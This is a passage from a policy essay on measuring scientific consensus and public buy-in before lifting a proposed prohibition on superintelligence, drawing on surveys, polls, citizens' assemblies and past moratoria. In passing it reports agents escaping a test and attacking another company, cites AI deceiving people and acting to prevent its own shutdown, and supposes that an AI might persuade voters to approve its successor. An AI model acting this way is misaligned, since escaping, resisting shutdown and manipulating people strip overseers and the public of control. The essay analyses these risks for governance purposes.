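Only 93.2% agreed, so a claim about as certain as any in modern medicine fell short of Vickers's own threshold. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some people choose "neutral" to avoid answering, and that others believe nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant said that the virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the result, because 93.5% of the physicists agreed.

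The result also depended on when the survey closed. Halfway through, after 4,505 replies, agreement was 95.2%, which would have passed. Of the 2,302 scientists who replied later, about 89% agreed. If the scientists who never replied resembled the late ones, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%.

### Agreeing on a text

Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, read the research on each question and rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They don't count papers or votes. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms for it: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Government delegates then approve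 the report's summary line by line.

These terms let readers see how a judgment changes over time. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause. That last phrase means the IPCC gave the claim a probability of at least 95%, whereas Vickers's threshold requires 95% of scientists to agree.

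The IPCC's method suits AI better than a vote in one way, because a panel can explain a disagreement as well as measure its size. But its likelihood scale ends at "virtually certain", which still allows a 1% chance of being wrong. A panel could call it virtually certain that a superintelligence won't kill everyone even if the expected loss were 80 million lives. A panel on superintelligence would need terms for probabilities of one in a million or less, and its members might not be able to use them honestly.

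AI's closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the text, so governments can't weaken it line by line. Governments also haven't committed themselves to its findings. According to the 2026 edition, current systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. This was a fair summary of the field, but it didn't show a consensus that superintelligence would be safe.

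### Who would count as an expert?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times. It now writes to every author it can reach from six leading conferences and journals. This rule is transparent and prevents the organizers from picking people they agree with. But a researcher can publish at these venues without having thought about controlling a superintelligence. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

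Safety specialists know those arguments much better, but they are a self-selected group, since people who think the danger is imaginary seldom spend a career on it. Audiences can be self-selected too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event, which adapted an AI Impacts question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

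Staff at AI companies have seen systems that nobody else has, but their salaries and shares depend on building more of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Yet her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%. So employees don't simply repeat what would help their employer, though Palisade says its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented.

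Vickers's team excluded scientists in industry, partly because they rarely have public email addresses. The exclusion hardly matters for a statement about viruses, but for AI it would remove many of the people who know most about frontier models. A company could supply a list of its researchers, but it would then have some influence over who answered.

The best way to handle financial interests is probably to have respondents declare them and to publish the results with and without those who have a stake. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave very few people who have trained a frontier model. Such a rule should also exclude safety researchers whose grants depend on the risk being serious.

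Specialists in regulation, arms control and security also have relevant knowledge. They could judge better than most computer scientists whether companies would follow the rules.

### What exactly would they agree with?

Small changes in wording can change survey answers considerably. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both figures and notes that the researchers can't fully explain the difference.

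"Superintelligence" needs a definition for the same reason. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 5.9% said superintelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Those respondents may have used a much lower standard than FLI does.

FLI's condition also combines three claims: that people can build superintelligence safely, that they can keep control of it, and that companies will take the necessary precautions. Most scientists could accept each claim without most of them accepting all three. If 95% accept each claim, at least 85% must accept all three. But if two-thirds accept each claim, there could be nobody who accepts all three, because a different third of the scientists could reject each one. The survey would therefore have to include the combined statement.

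A usable statement would name the rules that replace the prohibition, the harm, the period and the highest acceptable probability. One example would be "If the draft licensing law takes effect, the chance that superintelligence kills more than a million people within 20 years is below one in 100,000." Scientists could argue about whether that number was strict enough, but they would be answering the same question.

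A survey could also let each respondent set their own limit on acceptable risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compared national-security experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe with the risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Of these experts, 61% put the probability at or above their own limit. This method shows whether people find the risk acceptable without requiring them to agree on a number. But two people could both answer "acceptable" when one would tolerate a risk a thousand times larger, so a regulator would still need to publish the numbers behind the answers.

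### An invented example

Suppose a regulator puts a carefully worded version of FLI's condition to four groups. Every number here is invented, and for now everyone replies.

| Whose answers count | Number of people | Agree | Two-thirds threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | 10,000 | 80% | Met | Not met |
| Safety specialists | 500 | 40% | Not met | Not met |
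| Frontier company staff | 2,000 | 97% | Met | Met |
| Experts from other fields | 2,500 | 60% | Not met | Not met |
| Everyone together | 15,000 | 77.6% | Met | Not met |
| Average of the four groups | | 69.3% | Met | Not met |
| Average without company staff | | 60% | Not met | Not met |

An official who wanted to lift the prohibition could count everyone together and use the two-thirds threshold, while one who wanted to keep it could choose 95%, or leave out the companies and give the other groups equal weight. Each choice is defensible, so the regulator should make them before seeing any answers, when it can't yet tell which rules would produce the result it wants.

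Counting the two groups together also hides disagreement within the smaller one. Three in five safety specialists disagree in this example, but they make up only a thirtieth of the total. If a regulator thinks these specialists are likely to notice dangers that others miss, it should require their separate agreement.

Suppose that only 1,000 of the machine-learning authors reply, and 80% of those agree. If 65% of the 9,000 who didn't reply would also have agreed, the real figure is 66.5%, just below two-thirds. In general, if a share *r* of the people invited reply and a share *a* of those agree, true agreement lies between *ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*). Here, that range is 8% to 98%. To be certain of two-thirds agreement without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply, a regulator would need replies from at least two-thirds of those it invited.

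No survey of AI researchers comes close to that. AI Impacts had a 15% response rate in 2023 and about 10% in its latest round. It gives good reasons to think that its 2023 results weren't due to worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract those with no special interest. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

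That evidence is strong enough to trust a rough median, though Scientific American ran a critical article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The evidence wouldn't be strong enough to certify 95% agreement, because a few percentage points of bias could decide whether the prohibition ended.

### Where expert opinion stands

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses and analyzed 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

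None of these surveys included a question about FLI's condition, but the AI Impacts figures give a rough upper limit on the share of scientists who would agree that development will be safe. If 51% think the risk is at least 10%, then at most 49% think it is lower. Hardly anyone would call a technology safe if it had a one in ten chance of ending humanity. By that standard, agreement was below half, which would not meet any sensible threshold for "broad". This inference could be wrong, because respondents estimated the risk from AI as they expected it to develop, and some might think that a prohibition followed by strict rules would make it much safer.

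The field lacks a consensus on safety, but that doesn't mean it has one on danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that a large minority of researchers in the 2023 survey, 38%, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Its claim that the threat "should be addressed" has better support, because 72% of respondents in the latest round wanted more research on AI safety.

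Researchers disagree more about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years made them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In another survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favored it. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. These samples differ in size and quality, but each suggests a divided field. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with estimates of a 10% chance of extinction, since a person can hold that view and still worry more about something else.

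*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can usually see how the group answered before they revise. In late 2025, its 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these results don't give a probability of extinction. A Delphi study gives experts time to learn from each other, but it can also lead them to converge because some don't want to be outliers.

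A smaller poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts found no agreement on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk of a permanent catastrophe before 2050 at 60% to 80%. Others called the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

Some of the field's best-known scientists are at the two ends of this range. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In lectures that November, he said an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI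 as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the probability would be much lower in practice, but still thought the risk was exceptionally high.

His main new evidence was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. He argued that it had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and did not aim to seize full control. Those exceptions are large, but they concern the agents' goals, which developers are not very good at controlling.

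Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he believes the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI would mediate all the information people receive. It is therefore hard to predict whether he would consider FLI's condition met. He might agree that superintelligence could be controlled, but object if the new rules left a few licensed companies in charge of it.

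Lists of such estimates should carry a warning that the numbers are personal judgments and may refer to different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Christiano. In 2023, he used that number for the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and gave 22% for an AI takeover. He said in the lectures that any number was somebody's subjective opinion, because there was no quantitative model and no comparable set of past events. More surveys won't settle his disagreement with LeCun, though they can show how many scientists are on each side and whether new evidence changes their minds.

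### Could the consensus be wrong or manufactured?

Scientists have agreed on false claims. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Social pressure also played a part. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted that he had opposed the idea more firmly in public than in private because he enjoyed needling its supporters.

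An international survey would have shown that the South Africans disagreed and given people a reason to ask why. If scientists are slow to recognize that superintelligence is safe, people will wait longer for its benefits, and some will die of diseases it might have cured. But if scientists wrongly agree that it is safe, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This difference is a good reason to require consensus before lifting the prohibition, even though consensus usually lags behind the evidence, but it gives little reason to treat consensus as proof of safety.

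The public could still refuse if the scientific consensus were mistaken, but this protection is limited because most people would base their opinion partly on what scientists told them.

A manufactured consensus may be the bigger danger. Tobacco companies paid for doubt because it helped them keep selling cigarettes. Under FLI's prohibition, AI companies would gain from agreement, and they already employ many of the best researchers. They could manufacture a consensus without bribing anyone, by hiring optimistic researchers, funding optimistic research and letting the rest of the field shrink.

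No survey method can fully prevent this. A regulator could fix the list of eligible scientists before a company could shape it, publish results broken down by employer and funder, and repeat the survey a year later. The regulator should also protect dissenters. In the COVID-19 pilot, Vickers's team deleted the codes that could have shown who had voted, and left out any group with fewer than ten scientists. Employees of AI companies would need at least that much protection to disagree safely with their employers.

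### Could a few holdouts block it for ever?

A consensus can be broad without being unanimous. Among 1,000 scientists, a 95% threshold allows 50 dissenters and a two-thirds threshold allows 333. Vickers told Times Higher Education that a few dissenting scientists can make a consensus look weaker than it is. A survey prevents that by counting them.

The COVID-19 result suggests that a 95% threshold is nevertheless too high. If almost 7% of scientists won't agree that a virus causes the disease, contrarians and people who dislike the wording could alone keep the prohibition in place. A regulator could include a few undisputed statements in the same survey and compare the answers. If 93% accepted those and 92% accepted the statement about superintelligence, there would be little sign of real disagreement. The regulator would have to choose the undisputed statements in advance, since a badly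 worded one would get less agreement and make it easier to claim consensus on superintelligence.

Consensus among safety specialists is harder to measure, because those who became convinced the problem was solved might leave the field, and only the worried would remain. Requiring 95% agreement from them could make the prohibition permanent. A simple majority would be more reasonable, and the regulator could also count anyone who had worked on safety in the past ten years, so that researchers couldn't change the result by leaving.

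The hardest cases would involve dissenters who believed that the risk was very large. Suppose 95% of experts put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other 5% put it at one in ten. A vote would show overwhelming agreement that the risk was tiny, but the average estimate would be about 1 in 200, almost entirely because of the minority. A regulator that used the average would give the minority a veto, while one that used the vote or the median would ignore them.

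It seems better for the regulator to ask dissenters what they think would go wrong and what evidence would change their minds. If they describe a failure that nobody has tested for, the regulator should wait for the test, even if only a few people dissent. If they say, as Stephen Fry did, that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, no test could address their objection, and the regulator could reasonably go ahead without their agreement.

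## How could strong public buy-in be measured?

FLI never defined "strong public buy-in", but three days before it released the Superintelligence statement, it published a survey that sorts people by whether they are "bought in". Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The results are the best available guide to what FLI meant, and they show how hard it would be to establish public consent with a poll.

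### What FLI's survey found

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", close to the definition in the statement's preamble. Respondents counted as "not bought in" if they thought nobody should ever develop such systems, or that development should wait for confirmation that people could control them and make them safe. They counted as "bought in" if they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Sixty-four percent were not bought in, 16% were bought in and 16% were "ambiguous", with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

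The 64% combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation. (The newsletter's publisher receives money from FLI.) The 34% more or less share the position in FLI's statement, while the 30% reject it, because they would keep the prohibition whatever scientists found. Yet in the press release, Hardin attributes to all 64% the view that development should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable".

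The same release quotes Tegmark as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5% of respondents wanted development as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes the roughly 11% who were happy to leave development to normal business.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This figure matches the first 64% but comes from a separate question about a broader class of systems. In the same set of questions, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both policies, which are incompatible, so the answers show which policies people find acceptable rather than which one they prefer.

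Bryson Gillette measured buy-in "under current conditions". FLI's condition would matter most after scientists had agreed that development would be safe, and opinion might be quite different by then. The survey gives a rough idea of how much support there could be at that point.

| Who accepts superhuman AI once its safety is confirmed | Share of adults | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
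| Only people who were already bought in | 16% | No | No |
| Also people who wanted confirmation first | 50% | Too close to call | No |
| Also the ambiguous group | 66% | Yes | Too close to call |
| Also the remaining 4% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of three-quarters could be reached only if some of the people who said "never" changed their minds. Some might, since nobody could show them a safe system when they answered. But some of the 34% might find a new reason to refuse, such as the threat to their jobs.

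### What respondents read first

Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It said that several companies intended to build it, that proponents expected "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". Respondents then rated six possible benefits, including an end to disease, aging and death, and six risks, including human extinction.

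Respondents needed some description of the technology, because those who had heard only of chatbots would otherwise have been judging chatbots. The description listed equal numbers of benefits and risks, but its sentence about months or weeks gave a contested forecast without an opposing view. If Bryson Gillette asked its questions in the order it reports them, respondents had also just been thinking about extinction when they chose a policy. A regulator could measure the description's effect by giving half the sample a shorter one and comparing the answers.

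FLI had an interest in the results because it was about to call for a prohibition, but that doesn't make them false. Bryson Gillette also reported findings that were less helpful to a campaign for a ban, such as that 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI. FLI encouraged independent researchers to run similar studies.

FLI's claim that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards is weaker than it looks. Of the respondents who did best on a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone who had read about such incidents would score higher and probably worry more. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to letting companies take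 part in the decisions.

### Whom people want to decide

Bryson Gillette also asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the most popular choices, and the companies developing the technology came fourth. According to the Future of Life Institute, about half of adults favored either kind of scientific organization. Among the people who scored lowest on the quiz, the companies were the most popular choice.

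Many Americans, then, would apparently rather leave the decision to experts or officials. This suggests that they would accept superintelligence more readily if a body they trusted had approved it. Their consent would still matter, because a person can trust an agency to decide and still object to its decision.

Other polls found less agreement about who that body should be. Gallup found that 54% wanted the US government to make the safety rules and 53% wanted companies to write shared ones, so some people must have chosen both. They agreed more about testing, with 72% wanting independent experts to do it before release. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, but there was little agreement about who should regulate (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The companies would struggle to win consent by themselves, since 59% of adults in an April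 2025 Pew survey that FLI cites had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Why other polls give different numbers

University of Wisconsin researchers began surveying 2,519 Americans about AI two days after Bryson Gillette finished, and found much more favorable views. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% supported AI research and 49.5% rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. The survey's description of AI mentioned self-driving cars and music recommendations, so respondents were judging a different technology from superintelligence. Even with that description, just over a quarter agreed that creating AI was wrong, so some of the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI may object to AI of any kind. Evidence about superintelligence is unlikely to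 persuade them.

Wording also affects results when polls ask about nearly the same subject. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the questions from two national polls taken about a week apart in September 2026. CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 12% wanted them to stop while 43% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac University let people choose to stop or slow work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose to stop while 47% chose to slow down.

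Different survey methods and a week of news may explain part of the gap, but people probably find it easier to support a halt that has an end. Quinnipiac's condition is also weaker than FLI's, because an evaluation could be completed and still show that the system was dangerous.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, which gave them another reason not to choose a complete stop. Someone with that view might support a worldwide prohibition but reject an American one, so a poll on buy-in would have to specify what other countries were doing.

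Questions that combine several proposals are harder to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of likely voters supported the plan in a Data for Progress poll, more than twice the share who told Bryson Gillette "never". But someone who mainly wanted the pause could have supported the whole plan. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that when Politico asked people to choose between pausing more advanced models and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue.

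The highest figures come from questions that are easy to agree with. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by an advocacy group, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, and this one left out the possible downsides of waiting. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* found that 76% would require companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but that requirement would still let a company develop a superintelligence in private.

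Bryson Gillette returned to the subject in September 2026 with a survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% of whom opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). This doesn't show that opposition had fallen from 64%, because the earlier survey covered all adults and offered the option of waiting for confirmation. Without that option, people who would have chosen it could reasonably say they supported or opposed building superintelligent AI.

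These polls mostly measure how people feel about AI development now. To measure buy-in, a pollster would have to describe what scientists had agreed on, what rules would replace the prohibition, and who would own the resulting systems, and then ask whether development should go ahead. The wording of that description would considerably influence the answers.

### A poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress

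The simplest procedure would be to lift the prohibition when support in a poll passed a fixed level. Polls are cheap, and a government can repeat them every month. With 2,000 respondents, a regulator would need a result of about 69% to be confident of two-thirds support. But question wording is a much larger problem than sampling error. The share who wanted companies to stop differed by 18 points between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, about eight times Bryson Gillette's margin of error. Respondents also answer in a few minutes and have no responsibility for the result.

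A referendum has one official question, which both sides can argue about for months, and every voter can take part. Oregon requires a statewide vote before anyone builds a nuclear plant in the state. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and its local votes on AI have been about data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

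These results were clear, but they don't show that the same voters would reject superintelligence. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. Opinions about AI also played some part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that, in exit polls, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Conversely, in a national referendum on superintelligence, people could vote against it because their electricity bills had gone up.

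Legislators can study the evidence and write the new rules into the law that lifts the prohibition, but voters choose them for many reasons at once. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% of voters in the 2026 midterm elections said AI drove their vote. In the CBS exit polls, more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. Wiblin thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash that gave Democrats control of Congress. All three could be right, because an issue can matter to most voters without being the main issue for many of them. But no member of the new Congress could claim that voters had given an opinion on lifting a prohibition.

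Congress does have one advantage as a test of *strong* support, because lifting an AI prohibition would normally require more than a bare majority. Wiblin points out that a strict AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He was explaining why a prohibition would be hard to pass, but the same rules would also protect it, since 41 senators could block a repeal. A vote in Congress might still not satisfy FLI, whose Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for democratic support beyond a government's own decision.

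### An assembly chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before they vote. It addresses the main weakness of polls, that most respondents have had little time to think. It can also be fairly small. If the public splits 60 to 40 and organizers choose 100 people at random, the assembly's majority will differ from the public's only about 2% of the time. Many people decline the invitation, though, so organizers have to make sure that those who accept resemble the public as a whole.

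In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The essay appeared in September 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that the industry should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't slow down alone because they fear each other, and that the American and Chinese governments fear each other too.

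The choice countries face between a shared slowdown and a temporary lead has been compared to a stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay, but each can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the same way, a country that trusted its rivals to slow down would prefer to slow down with them.

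Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Evidence that the rival is keeping its promise can raise that estimate above 60%, without a world government forcing anyone to stop. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the laboratories bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply. An independent assembly is supposed to be more credible.

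The argument depends on both countries preferring a shared slowdown to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no witness could change that. According to Hendrix, Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests he puts a very high value on the lead. An assembly might persuade his voters that he was wrong, but it would need to do more than reassure him about China.

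In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a slower route in three stages. First, within months, AI models would consult people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want from the technology. Participants would then discuss the issues with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The result would not be legally binding, so it might influence a decision to lift a prohibition but would not settle it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has consequences for governments that ignore it.

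In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore regards the forums as proof that large-scale deliberation can work. They do show that it is feasible, but her account doesn't include how far participants changed their minds, which matters if the purpose is to find out what people think after hearing the evidence. The topics were also much easier than whether to accept a risk of extinction, and Meta was consulting people about its own industry.

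An assembly may be better at setting the terms of a decision than at making it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency and set the limits within which officials may act. It could also write the question for a referendum, choose the threshold and decide what information voters should receive. As with a survey of scientists, it should do this before anyone knows the likely result. The whole electorate would still make the final decision, which matters because people who were not selected for an assembly have not consented to what it decides.

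### Which public counts?

Nearly all the evidence about buy-in comes from Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, but people in every country would bear the risk of a superintelligence causing human extinction. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that people are already setting up a global citizens' assembly, though its first subject is climate. One design in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) combines a central assembly, chosen by lot across borders, with local assemblies that communities organize themselves.

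A global assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would include about 40 Americans and about 350 people from China and India. That is fair if everyone faces the same risk, but Congress seems very unlikely to accept the result. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their governments.

Requiring every country's consent would respect national governments but give each of them a veto. If each of 190 countries had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 15%. A more realistic rule might require consent in the countries where developers work, plus a large majority in a global assembly. That would expose some people to a risk they had voted against, as most national decisions about dangerous technologies already do.

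### Can the public change its mind?

Public opinion on AI has moved quickly. Quinnipiac found in April 2025 that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and eleven months later the figure was 55%. A favorable vote could therefore be out of date before a company finished training the system the vote allowed. A government could require support to last through several measurements over a year or two, and measure it again before each major step.

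The public also has to be able to withdraw its consent in practice. That would require someone who could still shut the superintelligence down and would do so if people voted for it. FLI's requirement that development be controllable helps make a shutdown possible, but whether anyone would carry it out depends on who is in control. If the public couldn't withdraw its consent later, there is a good case for requiring a higher level of support at the start.

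### Could somebody manufacture consent?

An industry that needed public support to resume development would have a strong incentive to spend money on winning it. The first attempts to buy political influence for AI in the United States were not very successful. The two largest networks of AI super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, takes these figures from an analysis by The Intercept. It adds that the networks did defeat one of their targets, and that the side calling for stricter rules had its own donors and transparency problems. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also reports that the committees struggled to turn spending into victories.

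This is only limited evidence that advertising couldn't produce buy-in, because the committees were trying to elect candidates rather than change people's minds about superintelligence. An advertising campaign might also need to change very few minds. If everyone in the Bryson Gillette survey except those who said "never" came to accept a safe system, support would be close to two-thirds, and persuading one adult in 50 could decide whether it reached that level.

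AI companies can also reach people more directly, through their chatbots. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Landemore, who wants companies to use their chatbots for the first stage of her consultation. A chatbot that asks people what they think about AI can also influence their answers, through the facts it mentions or the way it summarizes their views. Landemore acknowledges part of this problem, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. She suggests using several models to check each other, but a few companies would still control all of them, and those companies would share an interest in the public saying yes.

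The safest rule would be to keep AI models out of any procedure that decides whether to lift the prohibition. Human facilitators could run the assembly, and officials could publish everything its members read. People could still ask a chatbot at home how to vote. A regulator could compare the opinions of heavy users with those of people who rarely use AI, but a difference wouldn't prove that AI had persuaded anyone. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 42% of those bought in to superhuman AI used AI tools every day, but they may have liked the technology before they started using it.

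The risk of AI systems themselves swaying the vote would grow as they approached superintelligence. A system with its own goals might try to persuade people to approve a more powerful successor, and it could argue better than any human opponent. Voters would then have the most reason to doubt their own agreement when the decision was most important. It would be better to hold the vote early, while the systems people consult are still much weaker than the one they are being asked to allow.

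## How did earlier moratoria with conditions end?

Governments, scientists and voters have halted other activities until some condition was met. Five of these halts are close enough to FLI's proposals to compare. They covered recombinant DNA, gene editing that children would inherit, commercial whaling, nuclear power in Oregon, and US funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The halts on recombinant DNA and virus funding ended after safety rules were written. The other three have not ended, although some people went ahead with gene editing and whaling anyway.

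### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Its members worried, for example, that a common laboratory bacterium might acquire a toxin gene and escape. They wanted the delay to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough, so researchers could resume without knowing how dangerous the experiments were if they could contain the molecules.

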